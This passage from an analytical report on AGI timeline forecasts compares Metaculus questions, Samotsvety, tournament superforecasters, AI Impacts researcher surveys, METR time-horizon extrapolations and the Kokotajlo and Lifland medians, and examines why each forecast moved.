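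Metaculus lets users propose and vote on "key factors", but these are a poor guide to why the forecasts changed. On the weak question, 22 people voted for an AI becoming a student at a Viennese art school. In March 2026, the factor with the most votes on the general question was a war between China and Taiwan, followed by strong American regulation of AI companies. Both are possible future events, so they can't explain why the median had already moved. The page also labels both as making general AI arrive earlier, though they would probably delay it.

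By October 2026, the move to later dates had reversed. The median on the weak question was almost a year earlier than in July, and the median on the general question was about two years earlier. Most of the change on the general question came from forecasters abandoning late dates. Since October 2025, the community's 75th-percentile date had moved from 2045 to 2036, while its 25th-percentile date had moved by only about half a year.

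The weak question's 25% date was now 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of that probability may come from old forecasts that nobody has updated, but their weight is small. Forecasters may also think that a system already announced will turn out to qualify, which would be reasonable because the question resolves to the date of the first public description.

A third Metaculus question concerns the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026 its median was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives superintelligence in January 2030. The median date for the first general AI system was ten months later, even though a superintelligent AI should be able to pass that question's tests, which include assembling a model Ferrari. Participants in the 2023 discussion had noticed the same kind of conflict. Only 357 people had answered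 the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and medians do not have to add up exactly. Still, the gap had been larger a year earlier, at almost three years.

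## Samotsvety and the superforecasters of 2022 and 2023

Samotsvety and the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project are much more selective than Metaculus, which anyone can join. Both groups have strong records on short-range questions, but their median forecasts for human-level AI were almost twenty years apart. The superforecasters' median was 2060 in October 2022, and Samotsvety's was about 2041 in January 2023.

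### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Eli Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere started Samotsvety as a team on Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER. They then invited forecasters with strong records on other platforms, mostly Good Judgment Open. A few members were superforecasters, and about five had some expertise in AI. Most had read or skimmed a long report by Joe Carlsmith on the risk from power-seeking AI, which the group discussed section by section over several weekly meetings.

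In September 2022, the FTX Foundation, a grant-maker, asked Samotsvety when it expected AGI. The foundation roughly defined AGI as AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. Eleven members answered. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers, averaged the rest as odds, and reported a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%.

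Epoch AI then asked for an update, and the group met on 21 January 2023. This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person with better general knowledge than 95% of the population and access to experts. To pass, the machine had to seem more human than at least a third of the human participants to at least half of the judges. Samotsvety (2023) published the answers of the eight members who took part:

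| Member | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |

Six of the eight medians fall between 2034 and 2039. The other two raise the mean to 2041, while the median of the eight is 2038. F1 and F6 gave no year for a 90% chance because they put the chance that AGI ever arrives between 80% and 90%, as they thought a catastrophe could prevent it. The group's average 90% date of 2164 excludes these two, so it is too early for all eight members as a group.

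The 31% forecast for 2030 also accounts for the possibility that China blockades or invades Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if neither happened, but called this estimate highly uncertain.

Secondary accounts often give Samotsvety's probability of AGI by 2030 as 28%. David Atkinson calculated that number while updating Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts. In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), he explained that he had fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers and then combined the curves. Epoch AI lists the result as 28% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median of 2043.

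Atkinson's curve is close to the group's own figures in the middle but further from them at the ends. It reaches 10% in 2024, although none of the eight members gave a 10% date before 2025. It also reaches 89% by 2100, well above the group's 81%, probably because gamma curves assign no probability to "never".

80,000 Hours repeats the 28% in a review that it updated in 2026. The review also says, incorrectly, that Samotsvety used Metaculus's four-part definition, which includes the robotics test. The group used only the Turing test. Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast appears to be its most recent as a group.

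### Why Samotsvety's forecast moved

Linear interpolation between the January figures for 2030 and 2050 puts the chance of AGI by late 2042 at about 50%. The September figure for the same date was 32%. Samotsvety described its old forecasts as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which understates a difference of about 18 percentage points.

The members said they had thought more about the subject, including whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They had also used the latest AI systems, had seen others build new applications on them, and knew that Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. They now relied less on base rates, such as how long researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, and more on picturing how AI might progress year by year. Epoch AI considers this last change a large factor.

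Samotsvety did not list the new definition among its reasons for the shift, although the January milestone was probably easier to reach. The tournament's superforecasters forecast a similar pair of milestones, and their answers show roughly how much the definition can matter. Their median for a system that passes an adversarial Turing test and three other tests was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined almost exactly as the FTX Foundation defined it, would arrive by 2070. If Samotsvety's members saw even roughly the same difference between their two milestones, the new definition could account for their entire shift.

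Samotsvety's members may have pictured much the same AI under both definitions. The group told them to interpret the Turing test "in spirit", because judges might still be able to unmask a machine long after it had become economically important. If so, the new wording explains little of the shift in their forecasts. No member published a forecast under both definitions, so there is no way to tell how much of the shift came from the wording and how much from a change of mind.

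Changes in who took part may also have contributed, although Samotsvety says that the two sets of forecasters were very similar. In September, at least one member gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by late 2042, but in January nobody gave it less than 20% by 2030. That member must have dropped out, changed their mind a lot or thought the new milestone was much easier to reach. The averaging method made almost no difference, since averaging the January answers by odds gives 30%, 63% and 82%.

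### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project had named the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters each year.

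Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, whose members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. The teams had 59 questions to discuss and wrote summaries of the arguments on each side.

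Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecasters, so for long-range questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes the method for such questions. Participants could also win prizes for persuasive explanations. These rewards gave people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but reciprocal scoring tests knowledge of other people's opinions. If most forecasters are wrong about AI, someone can score well by predicting their mistakes.

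Two of the questions were directly about timelines. One was when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass four tests much like those for Metaculus's first general AI system, but with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The other was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which left the definition to him.

Hadshar reports the median answers, along with those from the survey after the tournament:

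| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 46% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

The samples were small. At most 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom. The later survey had 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts, but it offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no discussion.

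Forecasters stopped updating their predictions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On that day, Metaculus's median for its general AI question was 2040. The superforecasters' date was twenty years later, even though their question did not include the robotics requirement.

### The arguments and how little they changed

Participants who expected AI soon pointed to recent language models and to DeepMind's multi-task network Gato. They thought larger models might keep improving without a theoretical breakthrough. They also noted that AI had been reaching milestones earlier than forecast, and that people who had studied timelines closely, such as Cotra, tended to give earlier dates.

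Those who expected a longer wait replied that earlier approaches to AI had also improved quickly before reaching their limits, and that nobody can tell when growth will slow while it is still fast. They doubted that spending on training could keep rising at its recent pace, or that enough data existed to train AI on most of what people do. War, regulation or a catastrophe might also interrupt progress. One team doubted that developers would build a system with exactly the four abilities that advanced AI required, or prioritize testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also raised the possibility that humanity lives in a simulation whose operators might block AGI.

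Much of the disagreement was about which history to extrapolate from. One team explained that its members who forecast early dates were projecting from the models of the previous year or two. The others were thinking of about 75 years of AI research, during which many optimistic predictions had failed.

Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together, but not the AI experts. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the AI experts' spread tripled. Only five AI experts answered that question, so one or two of them could have caused the increase.

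Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the questions were too far from being resolved for a wrong answer to embarrass them. Their conclusion is mainly about existential risk, but the timeline forecasts also ended far apart.

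Participants had simpler explanations for the lack of movement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly across the 59 questions, according to his account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning and had to go back to his notes. People can hardly change each other's minds under those conditions, so the lack of movement doesn't show that they had heard the best arguments and rejected them.

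### Why the two groups disagreed

The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts probably does not fully explain why they differ. Samotsvety had already given AGI a 32% chance by 2042 in September 2022, before the tournament closed. The superforecasters gave only a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their forecasts.

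Different definitions cannot explain the gap either, because one pair of forecasts used nearly the same definition. For AGI as the FTX Foundation defined it, a straight line between Samotsvety's September figures gives about a 50% chance by 2070, while the superforecasters in the later survey gave 13%. That disagreement is far larger than the gap between 2041 and 2060 suggests.

The 13% figure is shaky, however. About 26% of the superforecasters in the survey gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. The tournament answers about Bostrom, again interpolated on a straight line, imply a roughly 40% chance by 2070. Superforecasters seem to have had no settled view of when AGI would arrive, and gave later dates when asked about it directly.

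The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100, close to Samotsvety's 81% for its own milestone. But they gave only a 1% chance by 2030, compared with Samotsvety's 31%. Both groups thought that AGI would probably arrive this century, and they disagreed mostly about whether it could come within a decade or two.

Reliance on base rates, a common explanation for late dates, only partly explains this pattern. Among other methods, some Samotsvety members still used Laplace's rule, which says that after n years without a success, the chance of a first success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). If AI research began in 1956, 66 years had passed without AGI by 2022, so the rule gives AGI an 11% chance by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 54% by 2100.

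Laplace's rule implies an implausible 50% chance of success in the first year of research. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model starts from a much lower chance, and Epoch AI lists its results as 6%, 11% and 20% for the same three years. The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than both methods for 2030 and higher ones for 2100, so they cannot have based their forecasts only on the number of years without success.

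McCluskey's account suggests that they used a different base rate, the record of predictions about AI. Many superforecasters suspected that the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. A history of hype is a good reason to discount an enthusiast's date, but it is little evidence of how fast the technology is improving. To go from that history to a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, a forecaster also has to believe that the systems of 2022 were nowhere near AGI, which requires some knowledge of those systems.

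Samotsvety's members probably had more of that knowledge. They had discussed AI for weeks and spent time with the latest models, while McCluskey struggled to get other superforecasters to look closely at recent progress. The tournament's AI experts also gave dates closer to Samotsvety's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the first questions to resolve, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than the experts did.

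The evidence for expertise is weaker in the later survey, which included more than twice as many AI experts. They gave AGI a 20% chance by 2070, not far above the superforecasters' 13% and below the 25% given by experts in all fields. McCluskey says he met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, so "AI expert" may have meant someone who had published on the risks of AI.

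Self-selection is hard to separate from knowledge, because people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to study it. Samotsvety acknowledges that members especially interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. It had also recruited some members through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. In the tournament, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

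Samotsvety tried to measure this bias in September 2022 by separating out the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. These five gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for all eleven forecasters, and a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 73%. Prior involvement in the movement made little difference within the group. But all five had chosen to join a team that spent weeks discussing AI risk, and had heard the same arguments as the other members, so the comparison cannot remove the effects of that choice or those arguments.

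If knowledge were the main cause, sceptics who studied the subject for longer should have moved towards the earlier dates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute that came close to testing this. The study had 22 participants and paired experts worried about AI with sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject but converged very little, the institute's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

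However, their dispute was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried experts gave 88%. Because the two groups differed so little on whether such AI would arrive this century, the study could not show whether 100 hours of reading would have raised a superforecaster's 1% estimate for 2030.

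## Surveys of AI researchers, 2022 to 2024

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in summer 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, with almost identical questions each time. The median year for HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey and another five years earlier in the 2024 survey.

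| Round | Answers | Response rate | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | | 2042 | | 2098 |

The forecasts for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that reported the medians, but not the 10% dates, in October 2026.

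Portfolio and some other accounts give the 2022 median as 2059 instead of 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding. Grace and colleagues also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which gives 2059, but respondents answered in the middle of the year, so 37 years and a few months would reach the start of 2060. Measured from 2059, the forecast moved 12 years in the next round instead of 13.

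The 10% date for HLMI moved only two years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and was still later than it had been in 2016. Measured from the year of each survey, however, the 10% date went from seven years away to four and the median from 38 years away to 24, so both distances shrank by roughly two-fifths.

### Whether the 13-year move is real

Different people answered in each round, so the forecast could have moved without anyone changing their mind. The most obvious change was in who was invited. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023, it invited every author it could reach from those two conferences and four more venues: ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

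Adding new venues to the survey explains almost none of the change in the medians. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their median year for HLMI was within three months of the other participants' median. For full automation of labour, the two groups' medians were about six years apart, which is small compared with the 48-year change.

The change is also unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, using a method that discounts extreme answers. They found that the time to a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by about 12 years, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17. The gap between the two surveys accounts for a little over a year of that, but even the low end of the interval leaves a drop of more than six years.

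The question format did not produce the change either. AI Impacts again assigned half of the respondents to each format, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years again forecast later dates. In 2023 their aggregate forecast for HLMI was 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the other format. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Non-response bias is harder to rule out, since about 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

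Grace and colleagues link only one of these differences, region, to earlier or later HLMI dates. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest did, and they were 84% as likely as average to respond. They made up about 39% of those who forecast HLMI. With equal response rates they would have made up about 46%, which should move the forecast about a year earlier.

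*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that surveys like this one may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Just 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

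In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, but argues that there are too few to matter. She adds that the median estimate of human extinction risk is still 5% among people who had barely thought about the social effects of advanced AI. This is good evidence that safety researchers did not inflate the extinction estimate, but it does not show whether they affected the timeline forecasts.

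A constant bias would affect both rounds and largely cancel out of the change between them. To produce the 13-year move, the bias would have had to grow sharply in 14 months. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023, which could signal such a change. But about 62% of respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast in each year, so the higher dropout rate in 2022 did not lower the share who answered that question.

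Average opinion therefore most likely did shift, though the size of the shift is less certain. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and the publicity could have attracted respondents who differed in ways that citations and region don't capture. Following the same people from 2022 to 2023, as Zhang and colleagues did with a small panel between 2016 and 2019, would have settled this.

The forecast for full automation of labour moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Only 202 people answered that question in 2022, and fewer than a hundred in 2016. Part of the 48-year fall may have occurred just because the 2022 result was unusually late.

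### Which milestones moved

The survey also asked when narrower tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, the 2023 round gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11. On average, the dates moved one year earlier.

The table below shows some of the largest changes among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, along with some milestones that barely moved or became more distant. The figures compare the number of years remaining until each milestone, so a respondent who kept the same date would show a fall of slightly more than a year.

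| Milestone | Change in years until a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Automate the job of AI researcher | −21.8 |
| Write a novel or story fit for the bestseller list | −6.1 |
| Automate the job of surgeon | −5.9 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | −5.0 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | −3.5 |
| Automate the job of retail salesperson | −3.5 |
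| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | −2.7 |
| Automate the job of truck driver | +0.1 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players using only video of the screen | +0.5 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | +3.5 |

Forecasts fell by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32 tasks, where chance alone would produce one or two such falls. Five of the seven tasks involve language: writing a bestseller, answering two kinds of factual question, and transcribing or translating speech. But the seven also include the running robot, so respondents were reacting to more than better chatbots.

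The forecast for AI researchers concerned the respondents' own job, which they seem to have thought unusually safe from automation. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose jobs in computing and mathematics most often, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

Forecast dates for the tasks moved one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI, but most of the tasks were also much closer. A task that was ten years away in 2022 and whose date moved one year earlier would have been about eight years away in 2023. That is a fall of about a fifth, around half the proportional fall for HLMI. Respondents apparently changed their view of HLMI more than their view of the steps towards it, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of forecast are largely unrelated.

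The contrast is sharper when the comparison starts in 2016. Grace and colleagues compare the later rounds with 2016 for 18 tasks, and the forecasts had moved later for 15 of them and earlier for three. The median year for HLMI, however, was 14 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in 2016.

Another set of questions offers a rough check on both headline dates. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace in each area, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. In Hanson's informal poll, which used much the same method, most areas would have needed more than 200 years.

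The 19-year estimate is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task than to the 93 they gave for every occupation, but it does not confirm the shorter forecast. Half of the areas would take longer than 19 years, and doing every task presumably requires success in more than half of them. On the other hand, the estimate assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

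### How far apart the respondents were

The aggregate dates hide very wide disagreement among researchers. The raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulated before any curve-fitting, show how wide it is. The middle 70% of answers fall between the values in the columns on either side of the median.

| | Early end | Median | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
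| Every task: chance within 20 years | 75% | 30% | 4% |
| Every occupation: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Every occupation: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% | 0% |

For every task, this range runs from 2030 to 2073, which is more than three times as long as the 13-year move in the aggregate forecast. Almost a third of respondents gave a date outside it. As in 2016, respondents seemed not to realise how much they disagreed. Only 10% of those asked thought they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

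Respondents' fitted probabilities of full automation of labour by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of about 50% for either year reflects hardly anyone's opinion.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski changed three steps in calculating the 2023 survey's headline forecast. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations, took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass through every answer.

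| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for every occupation, while Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The combined median is 26 years later than the widely reported 2047. Almost all of that gap comes from combining the questions. A straight-line estimate from the points in the table suggests that averaging the two original curves would give a median of about 2080 or a little earlier, so the switch from means to medians changed the 50% date by only a few years.

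That switch matters far more at the ends of the curve. The average of the two original curves would pass 20% in about 2037, eleven years before Adamczewski's curve does, and would still be at 65% in 2110, when his has passed 80%. The choice therefore affects estimates of how soon automation might plausibly arrive.

Replacing the gamma curves barely changed the median. In the worst fits Adamczewski examined, the curve missed the 10% or 90% answer but never the 50% answer.

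He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more influence to extreme probabilities. If two people give 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 5.5% and their geometric mean of odds is equivalent to 3.2%. If the first person lowers her estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%.

Adamczewski could not apply this method directly, because many fitted curves give probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that a single one would determine the result. When he limited the extreme values, he found that the original averaging was roughly equivalent to treating every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. He thought this too severe for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. As a result, the original averaging also largely ignores how confident the most confident sceptics are about the next decade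 or two.

Even if the two questions get different answers only because of their wording, the combined date of 2073 lies between the typical answers, so it may not be what any large group of researchers expects. Adamczewski prefers to quote the range from 2048 to 2103, which at least shows that uncertainty.

### The 2024 round

For the fourth round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and removed almost a quarter of them because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues had instead excluded faulty answers to individual questions. The two samples may therefore differ more than the shared list of venues suggests.

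The median forecast for HLMI was 2042, 18 years away, down from 24 years in the previous round. The date moved five years earlier, which is about the margin of error on the previous 13-year move, although the 2024 sample was more than twice the size of the 2022 one and should give a more precise estimate. The median for full automation of labour moved 18 years earlier, to 2098. The two milestones were now 56 years apart, the smallest gap in any round and little more than half the 104-year gap in 2022. According to Portfolio, the survey team still could not say why the gap was so large.

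The team warned that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey recruits from. Reminders and payments cannot fix this, because the survey only invites researchers who publish there. Staff at these companies see new systems before anyone else, but they also have commercial reasons to believe in rapid progress, so including them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. If they do expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their shrinking share of the sample has made the survey's move to earlier dates look smaller than it was.

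Grace and colleagues regard low response rates as less damaging than the effect of question wording. In an analysis of 199 surveys that they cite, the median response rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. AI Impacts' FAQ compares the 2023 round with another large survey of AI researchers, which had a response rate of 4%. On wording, Grace and colleagues argue that if seemingly trivial changes to a question can move the answer by decades, even the average of thousands of answers may be a poor guide to the true date.

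The 2024 answers were also old by the time AI Impacts published them in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers had given them. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for newer data in July 2025, Grace replied that the results should be out soon. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still cited the 2023 figure of 2047. The newer date, 2042, is what researchers expected in December 2024, before they had seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

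## Forecasts by specialists and expert panels, 2025 and 2026

A few specialists, several of whom work on the risks of AI, publish their reasoning and revise their forecast dates several times a year, unlike the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Since 2025, much of that reasoning has started from the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### From a time horizon to a date

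METR collects tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and rates the difficulty of each by how long a human expert takes to complete it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calls this the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. A system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with an 80% horizon of 90 minutes completes about four in five tasks that take an expert 90 minutes.

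If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, a forecaster needs only three numbers: the horizon today, its doubling time, and the horizon at which AI could automate coding or research. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Suppose it doubles every four months, and that automating coding takes an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow 1,333-fold. That takes 10.4 doublings, or about 41 months, so the forecast date is October 2029. Other inputs give these dates:

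| | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) | Three years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | July 2028 | October 2029 | April 2030 |
| Doubling every 5.5 months | June 2029 | January 2031 | October 2031 |
| Doubling every 7 months | April 2030 | May 2032 | April 2033 |

Tripling the required horizon from one year to three adds six months at the fastest rate, while slowing the doubling time from four months to seven adds two and a half years. Although METR can measure the doubling time, nobody can measure the required horizon until AI has automated the work. The dates also depend on the starting horizon. In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is just over twice the table's starting horizon and moves every date in the table four to seven months earlier.

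Many specialists expect the doublings to speed up, which they call superexponential growth. A system that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes could keep working on a task of almost any length, so later doublings should come more easily. If each doubling in the example took 10% less time than the one before, automated coding would arrive in July 2028 instead of October 2029. The horizon would become infinite by August 2029, so the choice of required horizon would hardly affect the date. The 10% figure is invented, and METR's data cannot yet confirm it or rule it out.

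METR's tasks are also unusually favourable to AI. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that they are cleanly specified and come from the fields where companies can most easily check a system's work and train on the result. The human experts are new to the code, and someone who worked on it daily might need a tenth of the time. He also cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks a system has a 50% chance of completing, the system always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest.

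### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, and Eli Lifland, a co-founder of Samotsvety, have published the longest series of dated forecasts of this kind. They co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027.

They forecast two main milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By AGI, they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects their earlier median years:

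| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | | |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) | | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | | |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | 2030 (a slightly harder milestone) |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
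| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

(For April 2026, the two AGI dates come from subtracting the "about 1.5 years" by which both men said their medians had moved.)

Kokotajlo's largest change came before any of these dates. His forecasts in 2018 imply a median of roughly 2070, and those in early 2020 imply 2050. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. Lifland long discounted forecasts from people drawn to AI safety because he assumed they were biased towards early dates. He moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and later moved it earlier again after GPT-4 and time spent with people who expected AGI sooner. Those people's confidence is weak evidence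 unless they knew something he did not.

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo and Lifland both had medians later than 2027. Kokotajlo had moved his to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and a colleague persuaded him to allow time for the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. The title used the year they thought most likely, which comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Some newspapers later compared that year with a new median and so reported a much longer delay than the two men had made to their forecasts. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reported that the date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s.

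Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. Kokotajlo chose the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and said in November that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland cited corrections to the *AI 2027* model and "downlift", the finding that AI tools could make programmers slower. He then saw early results from a new model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

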